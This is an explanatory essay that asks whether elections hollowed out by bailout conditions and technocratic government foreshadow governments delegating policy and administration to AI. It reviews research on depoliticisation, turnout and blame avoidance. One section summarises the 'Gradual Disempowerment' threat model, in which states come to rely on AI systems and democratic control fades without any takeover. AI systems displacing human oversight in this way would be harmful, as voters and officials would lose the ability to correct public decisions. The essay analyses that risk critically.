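# Hollowed elections as a precedent for delegating public decisions to AI

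## What does the comparison between hollowed elections and AI delegation claim?

An election lets voters replace the people who govern them, but it doesn't always let them change what those people do. Suppose the opposition in a country with healthy public finances campaigns for a higher state pension, wins, and raises it. In a second country, which borrowed heavily in a crisis and accepted a pension formula as a condition of the loan, the opposition makes the same promise and wins just as fairly. The pension there stays the same, because the lenders would stop paying out the loan if parliament changed the formula.

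Over the past few decades, elected governments in several democracies have handed important decisions to appointed experts, outside creditors or fixed rules while still holding elections. Some researchers expect something similar if governments come to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to design and administer policy. The comparison uses this history as evidence about what could happen with AI. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly which powers governments handed over, why politicians gave them up and how they got any of them back.

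*Delegation* means having another person, body or system make a decision that one has the right to make oneself. *Depoliticisation* means moving a decision, or the appearance of responsibility for it, away from elected politicians. The two often go together, but a minister can depoliticise without delegating anything, by persuading voters that nobody could have decided otherwise. Scholars have used the term "depoliticisation" loosely. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, found meanings that ranged from the absence of politics to a deliberate technique of government.

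A *hollowed election* is a free and regular election whose result changes little of what government does. The term excludes rigged elections. *Substantive choice* is the extent to which a different election result would produce different policy. It is hard to measure because nobody observes the government that the losing side would have formed. Substantive choice can also be small without anyone having taken anything from voters, since two parties may offer the same pension because nearly all voters want it. A researcher who finds that policy changes little after elections therefore still has to show that something other than agreement among voters kept it from changing.

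In the indebted country, a gap between two kinds of authority held it in place. Parliament kept *formal authority* over pensions, the legal right to decide, while the lenders had a large share of the *real authority*, effective control over what was decided.

### Where AI can enter the chain of delegation

Parliamentary government works by delegation at every level. Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* analyses it with agency theory, the study of how one party gets another to act on its behalf. A comparative book with the same title covers 17 West European countries from 1945 onwards and divides the process into four stages. Voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament delegates to the prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet divides the work among its ministers, and ministers delegate to civil servants. Civil servants then apply the rules to citizens,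 who are also the voters.

Accountability runs in the opposite direction from delegation, with the official answering to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. So delegation by a politician is, by itself, weak evidence about whether elections still matter. Votes can still affect decisions all the way down the chain as long as the people at each link can find out what the next link did, and can overrule or replace whoever did it.

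AI can enter at four points. Two of them belong to *policy design*, which means working out the options, rules and legal text from which politicians choose. The other two belong to *administration*, the application of rules to particular people, firms and cases. A disability benefit can illustrate all four:

- **Advice.** The minister's staff ask a system how to cut the cost of the benefit. It returns three options, and the minister picks one without ever seeing a fourth.
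- **Drafting.** A system writes the clauses that turn the chosen option into law, including the definition that settles who counts as disabled.
- **Recommendation.** Software scores each claim, and an official confirms or rejects the score.
- **Decision.** Software refuses the claim and sends the letter, and no official looks at the file.

An *automated decision* is an administrative decision that software makes or in effect settles, whether or not the software is AI. For example, if an official signs every decision but confirms 99 in 100 of the software's recommendations because she has four minutes for each file, the software has in effect settled most of those cases.

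A person keeps the formal authority in the first three of these arrangements, and often in the last, since the law commonly treats the software's output as the department's own act. Real authority can still shift in any of them. How far it shifts depends on things that a signature does not show, such as whether the minister has another source of options and whether the official knows enough to disagree. A job title does not show who controls the outcome either. Governments have long appointed *technocratic ministers*, people with no party affiliation chosen for their expertise, and in 2025 Albania named an AI system a minister.

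### Mair and Crouch on elections that decide less

The phrase "hollowing of Western democracy" comes from the Irish political scientist Peter Mair. Mair (2006), in *Ruling the Void*, argued that citizens and political leaders were both withdrawing from mass electoral politics. An older theory had called citizens "semi-sovereign" because some political decisions were beyond their control, and Mair thought they were losing even the partial control they had. He saw more indifference than hostility among citizens, many of whom had stopped believing that politicians had much bearing on their lives. He also saw a growing preference for experts among leaders and their advisers. The economist Alan Blinder, a former deputy head of the US Federal Reserve, proposed in 1997 that non-partisan experts should decide health and welfare policy in the way that central bankers set interest rates. Giandomenico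 Majone, a scholar of regulation, had argued in 1996 that politicians who think in electoral cycles handle long-term problems badly. Mair (2009), in *Representative versus responsible government*, argued that parties could not simply resist this trend, because governments have to honour outside constraints and inherited commitments as well as respond to voters. Those commitments had grown heavier, while parties had become too weak to persuade voters to accept them.

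Colin Crouch, a British sociologist, reached a similar view by a different argument in *Post-Democracy*, first published in 2003. As Crouch (2019) restated it in *Post-Democracy and Populism*, all the institutions of liberal democracy survive and function under post-democracy, but the energy of the political system has moved into small private circles of economic and political elites. He attributed this to globalisation, which had moved the most important economic decisions beyond the reach of national politics, and to the fading of the class and religious identities that once tied people to parties. Crouch claimed only that Western countries were moving towards post-democracy, not that they had reached it. In *Post-democracy after the crises*, Crouch (2020) admitted that he had underestimated xenophobic populism and paid too little attention to the institutions, such as independent courts,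 that protect democracy between its livelier moments.

Mair and Crouch both described a trend, but neither offers a measure of how far any country had followed it. Mair died in 2011 with his book on the subject unfinished. According to Tribune's *How the Centre Killed Democracy* (2024), the version an editor assembled from his drafts takes its details mainly from Europe, especially the European Union, and was already somewhat dated when it was published. The populist revolt that Crouch underestimated also complicates any simple forecast, because it shows that voters do not always respond to a loss of choice by losing interest.

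In Mair's account, the beneficiaries are mostly experts and European institutions, while in Crouch's they are mostly the corporate rich. An AI system that a large company supplies and a ministry defends as superior expertise could fit both accounts. Blinder and Majone's case for experts also applies to AI. On their reasoning, a system that has no election to fight and can read every regulation would be a better candidate than a committee of economists. Neither was writing about machines, though, and whether today's systems deserve that trust is a separate question.

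### Three ways to move a decision away from politicians

Mair and Crouch explain why elected politicians might lose power, but say less about what ministers do in the process. Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller addressed that in 2006, when they distinguished three forms of depoliticisation.

In the *institutional* form, the minister hands a task to an arm's-length body and keeps only the power to set its general aims. The British government did this in 1997 when it let the Bank of England set interest rates. In the *rule-based* form, the government commits to a rule in advance, so that its later decisions appear to follow from the rule. Britain's membership of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism from 1990 to 1992 obliged ministers to keep the pound within a band against other European currencies, and they could present high interest rates as a result of that obligation. In the *preference-shaping*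 form, politicians persuade voters that politics cannot or should not settle a matter, without transferring any task. In a passage reproduced in *Peter Mair on the death of parliamentary democracy* (Merrick, 2015), Tony Blair described progressive politics as a way to help people find their own solutions, with government providing none from above.

AI could serve any of these purposes. A ministry could treat an AI system as an arm's-length body or build a spending limit into software that calculates benefits. It could also tell voters that a model had found no affordable alternative, even if the model hadn't decided anything.

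Much of this literature identifies *blame avoidance* as a motive for delegation, which means arranging decisions so that voters hold someone else responsible for bad results. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2024) describes policymakers who shield governments from the consequences of unpopular policies by moving authority to less visible and less accountable places. But Burnham argued that politicians who distance themselves from a decision may paradoxically strengthen their control over it. A finance minister who sets the central bank's inflation target, then lets the bank take the criticism for high interest rates, has given up rather little control. The number of delegated decisions is therefore a poor measure of lost choice, for AI as much as for central banks.

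Critics also say the approach focuses too much on ministers. *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, in Policy & Politics, faults the main earlier studies, including Flinders and Buller's, for neglecting actors outside the state. Buller, Dönmez and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Depoliticisation, post-politics and the problem of change* that a theory about state elites misses the people in society most likely to challenge them. Both criticisms have some force for AI, because the firm that supplies a system and the claimants who might take the ministry to court are actors outside the state with interests of their own.

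### What researchers on AI risk claim about the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the AI forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small substitutions of AI for human work, without any machine suddenly seizing power. They say two things keep a state roughly in line with what its people want. The visible one is elections and public consultation. The other is the state's need for people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, who can all withhold cooperation. If AI replaces enough of these people, a government loses less by ignoring the public.

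Under these conditions, Kulveit and colleagues write, democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Politicians would still appear to decide, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says, and AI systems would carry out much of the implementation. This forecast covers every entry point in the disability-benefit example. Burnham's finance minister stays in control behind the scenes, whereas at the end of the process they describe, important decisions have become disconnected even from the politicians.

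That is the claim, and the evidence for it is of a different kind. Kulveit and colleagues do not compare any ministry before and after it adopted AI. They argue by analogy, chiefly from *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens, and from historical work by the sociologist Charles Tilly, who linked the growth of responsive institutions to rulers' need for money and soldiers. The analogy with oil is suggestive, but it is weakest where it matters most here. Many rentier states were never democracies, so they show how oil money can sustain an unaccountable government and tell us less about how an established democracy decays. Norway had parliamentary government long before it found oil and has kept it. (Norway also went on taxing its citizens heavily, so its case does not refute the argument either.)

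Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators such as the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in forming policy and the effect of democratic mechanisms on outcomes. These would be useful, but the proposal suggests that the evidence did not yet exist when they wrote, so their "might" is best read literally, as expressing a possibility.

Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, accept that AI could reduce human accountability, but think it could also bring the views of far more citizens into public decisions. They cite an experiment in which a language model read group members' private opinions and wrote a collective statement designed to win the group's support. Participants preferred the model's statements to ones written by people, and moved towards a common position. This is evidence that AI can help groups find out what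 they agree on, though a government would still have to act on the answer.

### Three predictions and what would count against them

If the history of hollowed elections is a guide to AI delegation, it yields three predictions, and any one of them could fail while the others held.

**Elections continue, but voters have less choice over policy.** The prediction is that governments would still hold free elections and parties would still alternate in office, but the results would make less and less difference to policies that AI systems had designed or administered. Two findings would count against this. One is that governments that rely on AI postpone elections, rig them or stop holding them. The other is that a new government gives the same systems new instructions, and benefits, taxes or inspections change about as much as they did after earlier elections. Continued elections alone are weak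 support for the prediction, since established democracies would probably go on voting anyway. It also needs evidence that voters' choice has shrunk and that AI contributed to this.

One prediction is that politicians will hand decisions to AI partly so that they can blame it when results are bad. If so, they should be keenest to delegate decisions that make enemies, such as refusing claims or picking firms for inspection, and should keep for themselves the announcements that win votes. Evidence that delegation followed cost and workload, regardless of who was likely to be angry, would count against the prediction. Kulveit and colleagues do not include blame among the incentives they list for governments, which are competition between states, administrative efficiency and tighter control, so this prediction rests on the depoliticisation literature alone. If voters blame the minister anyway,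 politicians may still have delegated in the hope of escaping blame, but one would expect that motive to weaken as they learned that it didn't work.

*Reversal* is the return of a delegated decision to elected politicians or to officials who answer to them. If the comparison holds, the methods that politicians, courts or voters used to take decisions back from appointed bodies or older software should also work for AI. Strong evidence against this would be a government that wanted a decision back and had the legal right to it, but could not take it back because it no longer had the *administrative capacity*, meaning the staff, skills, records and systems needed to do the task itself. A government that never tried would be much weaker evidence, since it may be content with the arrangement.

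### When a precedent supports a forecast

A precedent supports a forecast only if the causes of the old outcome are also present in the new case. Independent central banks, creditors' loan conditions and benefit software can all reduce voters' influence, but they do so by different means, so this shared outcome is not enough to predict what will happen in the next case.

Some of the causes apply well to AI delegation. A politician who wants to avoid blame can hand a decision to anyone or anything, provided that voters find the excuse believable. The argument from complexity also applies, and probably gets stronger as AI systems improve. The weakened parties Mair describes have few members and little policy staff of their own, so they would struggle to question a system's advice.

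Creditors' power is a poor precedent for AI. Lenders could impose a pension formula because they could withhold money. Software has no such power over a finance ministry, although the company that supplies it may gain some if the ministry cannot function without the product. In this respect, AI might even leave voters with more choice than the older arrangements did. A central bank has a statute and a governor with a fixed term, and is meant to resist instructions from a newly elected government, whereas a new minister who controls a benefit system could in principle order different rules in her first week.

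Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the weakest point in the precedent, which is that past institutions, however badly they behaved, still needed people to run them. That need left people some influence and limited how far things could go. Every appointed body in the history of depoliticisation had staff whom a parliament could question, and a government that took a task back could hire people who knew how to do it. A ministry that has let its caseworkers and policy staff go would have the same legal right to take a task back, but far less ability to do so. A new minister who wanted to change the rules would need someone in the ministry who could write them down correctly, and someone else who could tell whether the system was following them.

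## What happened to elections when decisions moved out of elected hands?

The indebted country with the fixed pension formula has real counterparts. Between 2010 and 2013, the governments of six countries that use the euro accepted outside control over much of their economic policy in return for loans or for help in the bond market. All six went on holding free elections. Greece held four parliamentary elections and a referendum between May 2012 and September 2015. Political scientists have studied these elections more closely than any other hollowed elections, so they provide the best evidence of what voters lost and how they reacted.

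### What the loan agreements fixed

Greece ran out of affordable credit first. On 3 May 2010 its government signed a memorandum of understanding with the "Troika" of the European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the International Monetary Fund. Ireland signed one in November 2010, Portugal in May 2011 and Cyprus in March 2013. Each memorandum detailed what the government had to do to keep receiving its loan.

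The lenders demanded much more than a balanced budget. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Why vote when you cannot choose?*, lists cuts to public employment and state pensions, laws that made it easier to dismiss workers, and weaker bargaining power for trade unions. The lenders also asked for fiscal rules that would stop later governments from running large deficits again. These rules mattered most for elections because they constrained whichever government voters chose next, as well as the one that had signed the agreement.

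Spain and Italy came under similar but less formal pressure. According to *Democracy without Choice* (Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso 2017), the ECB offered in 2011 to buy the two countries' bonds, which would lower their borrowing costs, if they followed its instructions on austerity. That September, Spain's two largest parties together amended the constitution to limit deficits and public debt. Spain signed a memorandum in 2012 to rescue its banks, but Italy never signed one. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to group Italy with the others, and their choice affects some of the results below.

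Governments then changed hands without much change in economic policy. Alonso (2014), in *You can vote but you cannot choose*, observed that opposition parties in these countries won office and carried out the same or very similar unpopular measures to those that had brought down their predecessors. Spain's Socialists adopted austerity in 2010, against their own programme, and lost the November 2011 election to the conservatives under Mariano Rajoy. Rajoy continued the cuts, and told a press conference in February 2013, "I have not fulfilled my promises but I have fulfilled my duty".

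In two countries even the prime minister came from outside electoral politics. In November 2011 Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB, took over in Greece, and Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, took over in Italy. Turnbull-Dugarte describes both governments as "installed" to guarantee that their countries would comply. That describes their purpose fairly but leaves out the role of elected politicians. Both parliaments voted for the new prime minister and could have removed him. Most of Papademos's ministers were party politicians, but none of Monti's were. Greece held elections within six months and Italy in February 2013, when the centrist alliance Monti led won about a tenth of the vote.

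### The Greek referendum and the choices that remained

The radical left party Syriza won the Greek election of January 2015 on a promise to end austerity. When talks with the lenders stalled, the government put their latest terms to a referendum on 5 July, and more than 60% of voters rejected them. Eight days later the government accepted a new programme in outline. According to Turnbull-Dugarte, its conditions were harsher than the ones voters had turned down. Syriza called another election for September and won again. Häusermann, Kurer and Wüest (2018), in *Participation in hard times*, put September turnout at 56%, down from 63% in January and 74% before the crisis.

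Greece's 2015 bailout referendum is a clear case of a vote that failed to change a policy. The Greek parliament had the formal authority to refuse the lenders' deal. But the government had closed the banks to stop a run on deposits, and refusal would probably have forced Greece out of the euro, which most Greeks wanted to keep. Turnbull-Dugarte concludes that the people answered and the government ignored them. One could also say that voters wanted to end austerity and keep the euro, but the lenders would let them do only one. Syriza's second victory fits either reading, since some voters may have accepted its decision while others may have seen no party that could have done better.

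Alonso argues that these governments had more autonomy than they admitted. They took part in the joint decisions of the European Council, where the heads of national governments meet, and they kept the legal right to leave the European Union, but at home they presented austerity as imposed by others. She also points out that voters in Germany and other creditor countries wanted austerity in the south as a condition of any help, and that their governments responded to them. The euro crisis is therefore a less pure example of rule by experts than the word "Troika" suggests, because the power that Greek voters lost went partly to unelected officials and partly to politicians elected in other countries.

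The memoranda covered economic policy and public administration, and governments still differed on other matters. In the summer of 2015, for instance, the Syriza government passed a law that opened citizenship to many children of immigrants. Elections could also change economic policy again once a programme ended. Portugal left its programme in 2014, and a Socialist government that took office in November 2015 reversed cuts to public-sector pay and raised the minimum wage while reducing the deficit, though it still had to respect European limits on borrowing.

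The range of parties on the ballot widened. Häusermann and colleagues cite studies of Greece, Spain and Portugal that found more disagreement between parties during the crisis, and new challengers such as Podemos in Spain and the Five Star Movement in Italy added to it. Earlier research had suggested that exposure to world markets pushes left and right parties towards the same economic positions, although Turnbull-Dugarte notes that other scholars dispute this. Greek and Spanish voters therefore had more distinct programmes to choose from in 2015 than in 2007, but the range of programmes that a winning party could carry out had shrunk.

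### Turnout in the countries under pressure

If voting changes less, fewer people should bother to vote. That is the reasoning behind most of the research on these elections, and turnout did fall steeply in most of the countries concerned. Häusermann and colleagues give these figures:

| Country | Turnout before the crisis | Turnout at a later election |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | 89% | 79% |
| Greece | 74% | 63% (January 2015), 56% (September 2015) |
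| Italy | 84% | 75% |
| Portugal | 64% | 60% |
| Spain | 76% | 69% |

The figures are weaker evidence of the programmes' effect on turnout than they seem. The lower figure for Portugal comes from the 2009 election and the one for Cyprus from 2011, before either country had signed a memorandum. Turnout in Italy had been falling since the late 1970s. Ireland, which is missing from the table, voted in February 2011, three months after its memorandum, and turnout rose from about 67% to about 70%. Attributing part of the decline to the programmes requires an estimate of what turnout would have been without them.

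Turnbull-Dugarte used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of intervention on turnout. He compared the change in turnout in five countries that came under intervention (Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain) with the change over the same period in the other Western European members of the EU. If turnout fell by 8 points in the first group and 2 points in the second, the estimated effect would be the 6-point difference, because the first group's turnout is assumed to have been falling by 2 points anyway. His actual estimate was a fall of 5.7 percentage points, after adjusting for each country's usual turnout, the general trend, turnout at the previous election and the budget deficit.

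The method assumes that turnout in both groups would have moved in parallel if the lenders had not intervened. Nobody can check this directly, though the two groups' similar turnout before the crisis gives it some support. But the five countries also had much deeper recessions than most of the others, and a recession can lower turnout no matter who makes economic policy.

He therefore also used the European Social Survey, which asks people in many countries whether they voted in the last national election. Among about 114,000 respondents from 15 states between 2002 and 2017, he compared people of similar age, education, income, employment status and interest in politics. Those in a country under intervention were about 5 percentage points less likely to say they had voted. The estimate stayed at 5 points when he adjusted for the deficit or for the change in unemployment. People overstate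 how often they vote, and 84% of these respondents said they had voted, but he reports that the exaggeration did not differ between countries under intervention and the others.

The two estimates agree, but they aren't independent tests because they cover some of the same elections. Schraff and Schimmelfennig (2019) provide some outside support. Turnbull-Dugarte reports that they also found that bailouts lowered turnout. They used a synthetic control, an artificial comparison country made from a weighted mix of countries that had no bailout.

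### Which voters stayed at home

In the survey, the fall in turnout appeared among people with more than about eleven years of education and among those who placed themselves on the left or in the centre. Turnbull-Dugarte found no clear fall among less educated people or on the right. His explanation is that educated voters were more likely to understand how little a new government could do, and that right-wing voters had lost little because the memoranda resembled what right-wing parties already proposed.

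His finding that the fall was concentrated among educated and left-wing voters is tentative. Detecting a fall in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. A more direct test is whether the effect of intervention changes with education or ideology, and in his appendix neither change is statistically significant. The effect does change significantly with interest in politics, with a larger fall among people who follow politics closely. These tests use a different scale from the percentages, so they don't refute his finding.

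The evidence that constraints on government change who votes is stronger for education than for ideology. Häusermann and colleagues used four rounds of a survey conducted in 28 countries from 2006 to 2012. They measured how constrained each government was by its deficit, the interest rate on its bonds and whether it had accepted bailout conditions. The most educated people were around 10 percentage points more likely to vote than the least educated where constraints were weak, as is usual in rich democracies, but education made no difference to turnout where constraints were severe.

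In the countries that the crisis hit hardest, turnout fell by 7 points among highly educated people and by 8.5 points among everyone else. It is surprising that the two declines were so close, because far fewer highly educated people had lost jobs or income. But the link between education and constraint was clear in 2010 and not in 2012, when Spain, Ireland and Portugal were all under bailout conditions. If educated voters had simply realised that elections no longer decided economic policy, one would expect the link to have lasted.

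The fall in turnout among left-wing voters may not show that lost choice kept people from voting. Turnbull-Dugarte treats it as evidence of this because a recession should have discouraged voters of every persuasion. But left-wing voters also had the most reason to be angry about the cuts. Someone who stays at home because her own party cut pensions might well have done the same if the party had been free not to cut them.

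### Technocratic ministers and turnout

More countries have had ministers without a party than have had a programme with the Troika. *The consequences of technocracy on electoral participation* (Angelucci, Emanuele and Improta, 2025) covers 371 general elections in 20 Western European countries from the end of the Second World War to 2022. The researchers estimated how turnout varied with the share of ministries that technocrats had held in the last cabinet before each election, allowing for compulsory voting, the electoral system, the number of parties and the distance between them, economic growth, corruption and the long-term decline in turnout.

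Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower after a fully technocratic cabinet than after one with no technocrats. Within the same country, the difference was 2.7 points. Both figures describe an extreme case. On average, technocrats held 7% of ministries, and a cabinet in which they held a fifth would be associated with turnout about 0.7 points lower. Compulsory voting, for comparison, was associated with turnout nearly 11 points higher.

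The cabinet in office just before an election can be a short-lived caretaker, which might have distorted the result, but the finding held for the average share of technocrats over the whole parliamentary term. Reverse causation or a third factor is harder to rule out. Parties tend to appoint technocrats after losing voters' trust (partly to escape blame, on one account), and people who distrust parties also vote less. The model controls for economic growth and corruption but not for trust.

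Angelucci and colleagues found that the association was absent in the first decades after the war and clear from the late 1980s, which fits Mair's account of growing outside commitments. They also say that it peaked after the 2008 financial crisis. Their model cannot really support this, because it allowed the effect to change only by the same amount each year and so could not have detected a peak.

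The same model also contains a result that is hard to reconcile with Turnbull-Dugarte's. If EU programmes cut turnout by 5 or 6 points, the model's separate term for elections held under a programme should be clearly negative. The estimate is instead positive, at 2.5 points, and its standard error gives a range of about −2 to 7 points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

There are several possible reasons for the conflict, and some work better than others:

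- Only about 1% of the 371 elections took place under a programme, which means four or five elections. One unusual result, such as Ireland's in 2011, could shift the estimate a good deal.
- The baseline is different. Angelucci and colleagues measure programme countries against elections held outside the EU, including those in countries that had not yet joined. Turnbull-Dugarte measures them against other EU members in the same years.
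- The definitions differ as well. Angelucci and colleagues require a signed memorandum, which Italy never had, while Turnbull-Dugarte counts Italy from 2011. This probably explains little, because his survey result survived when he left out any one of the five countries.
- The term for technocrats might have absorbed some of the programmes' effect, since the Greek election of May 2012 and the Italian one of 2013 both followed technocratic governments. But the term for programmes was already positive, at 1.8 points, before technocrats entered the model.

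Three analyses designed to look for a fall in turnout under the programmes found one, so a fall is still more likely than not. Its size is much less certain than "5.7 points" suggests. The estimate for technocratic ministers is based on far more elections, but it is smaller and is weaker evidence of causation.

### Lost autonomy or a bad economy

Surveys show what people think of their democracy more directly than turnout does. Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso used surveys of about 152,000 people in 13 eurozone countries between 2002 and 2014. They estimate that in 2007, a typical person in the countries that later came under intervention had a 60% chance of being satisfied with the way democracy worked in their country. By 2013, that had fallen to 25%. In the rest of the eurozone, it fell from 73% to 69%.

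They think people were reacting to discovering that their governments could no longer choose policy. Euro membership had limited those governments for years, but few voters noticed until a bailout made it obvious. If this is right, satisfaction should have dropped in each country when its own intervention came, and that is roughly what they found. Only Greece had signed a bailout agreement by the time of the 2010 survey, and satisfaction there fell by about 19 points relative to countries without an intervention. Countries that had interventions later showed no significant extra fall that year. When these countries joined the comparison in 2011, the estimated gap was 14 points, and in 2012 it was 10.

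In Germany, by contrast, satisfaction with democracy rose between 2003 and 2007, even though the country went through painful labour reforms that held down wages and increased inequality. Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso attribute the difference to who made the decision, since Germans had elected the government that chose the reforms. A European survey provides separate evidence that people care about this. In it, 66% said a government should change its plans if most people disagree with them, and 17% said it should carry on. The comparison between the two countries is imperfect, however, because Greece's slump was far deeper than anything Germany went through in those years.

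Two limitations of the study leave room for a simpler explanation. It didn't measure whether people thought their government had lost its autonomy, because the surveys had no question about this. The closest evidence is that more people had heard of the ECB and the European Commission after the crisis began, with the largest increase in the countries under pressure. The study also controls for little of the economy. The main model includes the budget deficit, and one further check includes household income, but neither includes the unemployment rate. By 2009, before any bailout, a gap of about 13 points had already opened between the two groups of countries. That gap disappears only if the model gives each country its own trend over time.

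*Perceived Government Autonomy, Economic Evaluations, and Political Support During the Eurozone Crisis* (Devine, 2019) tested the two explanations against each other, using surveys from all EU countries in 2009 and 2014 with roughly 17,000 to 21,000 people in each. Respondents rated how responsible the national government and the EU were for the state of the economy. If they held the EU more responsible, Devine classed them as seeing their government as constrained. If lost autonomy caused the discontent, these people should have been less satisfied with democracy in 2009 and less trusting of parliament in 2014.

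Across all countries, he found no significant difference in either year between people who held the EU more responsible and those who held it less responsible. In Italy and Portugal in 2009, people who held the EU more responsible were more satisfied, with odds about 1.4 times as high. In Greece in 2014, they trusted parliament more. Views of the economy, however, mattered a great deal everywhere. A smaller survey of about 800 people in Portugal in 2012, a year after its bailout, had the same result.

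This is evidence against Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso, but it isn't conclusive. Voters can blame the EU for the economy without believing that their own government has no choice, and those who blame the EU may forgive politicians at home, which would hide any damage from lost autonomy. Devine also compares people within the same country. If nearly everyone in Greece had learned in 2010 that the government had no choice, satisfaction could have collapsed throughout the country, and the drop wouldn't show up in a comparison among Greeks. People's views of the economy may also be an effect of their dissatisfaction rather than a cause, since someone who is fed up with the political system may describe everything more negatively, including the economy.

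Häusermann and colleagues found that in the least constrained countries, highly educated people rated their satisfaction with democracy at 6.2 on a scale up to 10, and less educated people at 5.6. In the most constrained countries the order reversed, with the highly educated at 2.5 and the less educated at 3.3. A bad economy does not easily explain this reversal, because less educated people lost more jobs and wages and so would be expected to be less satisfied. Highly educated people may have better understood what the bailout conditions meant, but they may also have followed the bad economic news more closely.

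Devine reports that Schraff and Schimmelfennig found that bailouts reduced satisfaction, but by less than earlier studies had estimated. The effect was large in Greece and Spain but almost absent in Ireland and Portugal, and overall it had disappeared after six years. They concluded that economic results mattered more to people than damage to the democratic process. That explanation seems more likely on present evidence, though lost autonomy may also have contributed in the countries where the crisis was worst. The slump and the loss of control happened together, so no study of these countries can completely separate their effects.

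### Protest, new parties and older causes of abstention

People who stop voting may turn to protest instead, but the evidence for this is thin, even though large crowds occupied squares in Madrid and Athens in 2011. In a 2016 study of protests against austerity, Genovese, Schneider and Wassmann found, according to Devine's summary, that intervention reduced protest in the countries that experienced it. If so, some people may have withdrawn from both voting and protest. Others switched their votes to new parties, which is closer to the populist revolt that surprised Crouch than to the indifference Mair described.

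Research on long-term turnout also weakens the case that people vote less because they have less choice. Kostelka and Blais, as summarised by Angelucci and colleagues, argued in 2021 that two other causes account for most of the worldwide decline in turnout since the mid-twentieth century. The first is that people who grew up in relative affluence hold different values from their parents, and more of them think that protest and other kinds of action work better than voting. The second is that voters get tired because countries now hold more elections, including those for regional assemblies, the European Parliament and directly elected presidents.

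This is a serious challenge to Mair's explanation of the long decline, but a much weaker objection to the studies of the euro crisis. Generational replacement is slow and happens in every country at once, so it can't explain why turnout would fall further in a few countries than elsewhere within a few years. The objection has more force in the case of technocratic ministers, because both the number of these ministers and younger generations' share of the electorate have grown since the 1980s. Angelucci and colleagues control for a general downward trend and the time since the last general election, but not for the age of voters or the number of other elections.

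### Outside constraint and voluntary delegation

The best-measured cases involve outside constraint, so they are limited as evidence about delegation. Ministers in Athens and Lisbon handed over pension policy because they could no longer borrow and their lenders insisted for reasons of their own, not because they thought experts would handle it better. A government that chooses to give a decision away can normally set the terms and may be able to take it back. Appointing technocratic ministers is closer to this kind of delegation, because elected parties usually choose to do it, and the estimated effect on turnout is smaller in those cases.

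The founding of the euro is a better example of large-scale voluntary delegation. The governments that joined gave up their own monetary policy to the ECB and accepted limits on their deficits, though no crisis forced them to. Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso point out that voters showed no sign of minding. In the countries that later needed help, the estimated chance that a typical person was satisfied with democracy rose from 52% in 2002 to 60% in 2007. Their economies were mostly growing, the EU enforced its deficit rules loosely, and investors were still willing to lend to all of them. Voters reacted strongly only after 2010, when the loss of control was public and coincided with a deep recession. Voters may not react to a transfer of power that is gradual and painless, so steady turnout would be poor evidence that elections still decide as much as before.

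## Why did politicians give decisions away, and did it spare them blame?

Politicians have chosen to hand many decisions smaller than monetary policy to regulators, commissions and contractors, even though they compete hard for the right to decide. One explanation is that making a decision can lose a politician more votes than it wins.

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, based this explanation on *negativity bias*, voters' tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose a government takes £100 a year from each of a million pensioners and gives it to a million parents. The pensioners will be angrier than the parents are grateful, so the government loses support even though the gains equal the losses. Weaver concluded that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Making someone else decide,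 which he called "passing the buck", is one of several strategies he described. Politicians can also keep an awkward question off the agenda, find a scapegoat, or change sides once a position becomes unpopular.

Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, asked why the US Congress sets up regulatory agencies when it could write laws for the courts to enforce. One possible reason is that delegating lets legislators "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" for the consequences. If a law requires a particular filter, the factory owner who pays for it knows that Congress is responsible. Congress can instead tell an agency to keep the air clean, take credit for the clean air, and leave the agency to order the filter. Fiorina offered this as one of several answers, most of them compatible with each other, and did not claim to have settled the question.

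In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, argued that officeholders who fear blame can change how they present events, which policies they follow, or who is formally in charge. Delegation is an example of the last, which he called an "agency strategy". Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between avoiding blame in anticipation of trouble and in reaction to it. Delegation has to be done in anticipation, since a minister who wants an agency to answer for a failed inspection must have already put it in charge of inspections.

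Politicians do blame officials when things go wrong. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports Moynihan and Nielsen's finding that elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only if the data showed poor performance. This is evidence of how politicians use an existing arrangement, which they may have set up for some other reason.

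### Blame avoided against credit given up

The blame motive comes down to a simple condition. Delegation pays when the blame a politician can expect to avoid is greater than the credit she can expect to give up:

chance of failure × blame avoided > chance of success × credit given up

"Blame avoided" is the blame a politician would get after deciding herself minus the blame she would still get after delegating. "Credit given up" is the same calculation for credit.

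Suppose a health minister is considering merging two hospitals' emergency departments. (The numbers here are invented.) If the merger goes badly, her approval falls by 12 points if she ordered it, but by only 4 if a commission did. If it goes well, her approval rises by 6 points if she ordered it and by 2 if a commission did. Delegating therefore leaves her 8 points better off after a failure and 4 points worse off after a success.

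With a 50% chance of success, delegating avoids an expected 4 points of blame and gives up an expected 2 points of credit, so she should delegate. With an 80% chance, it avoids 1.6 points of blame and gives up 3.2 of credit, so she should order the merger herself. Delegating is the better choice until the chance of success passes two in three. Negativity bias raises that threshold, which would be 50% if a success brought her as much credit as a failure brought blame.

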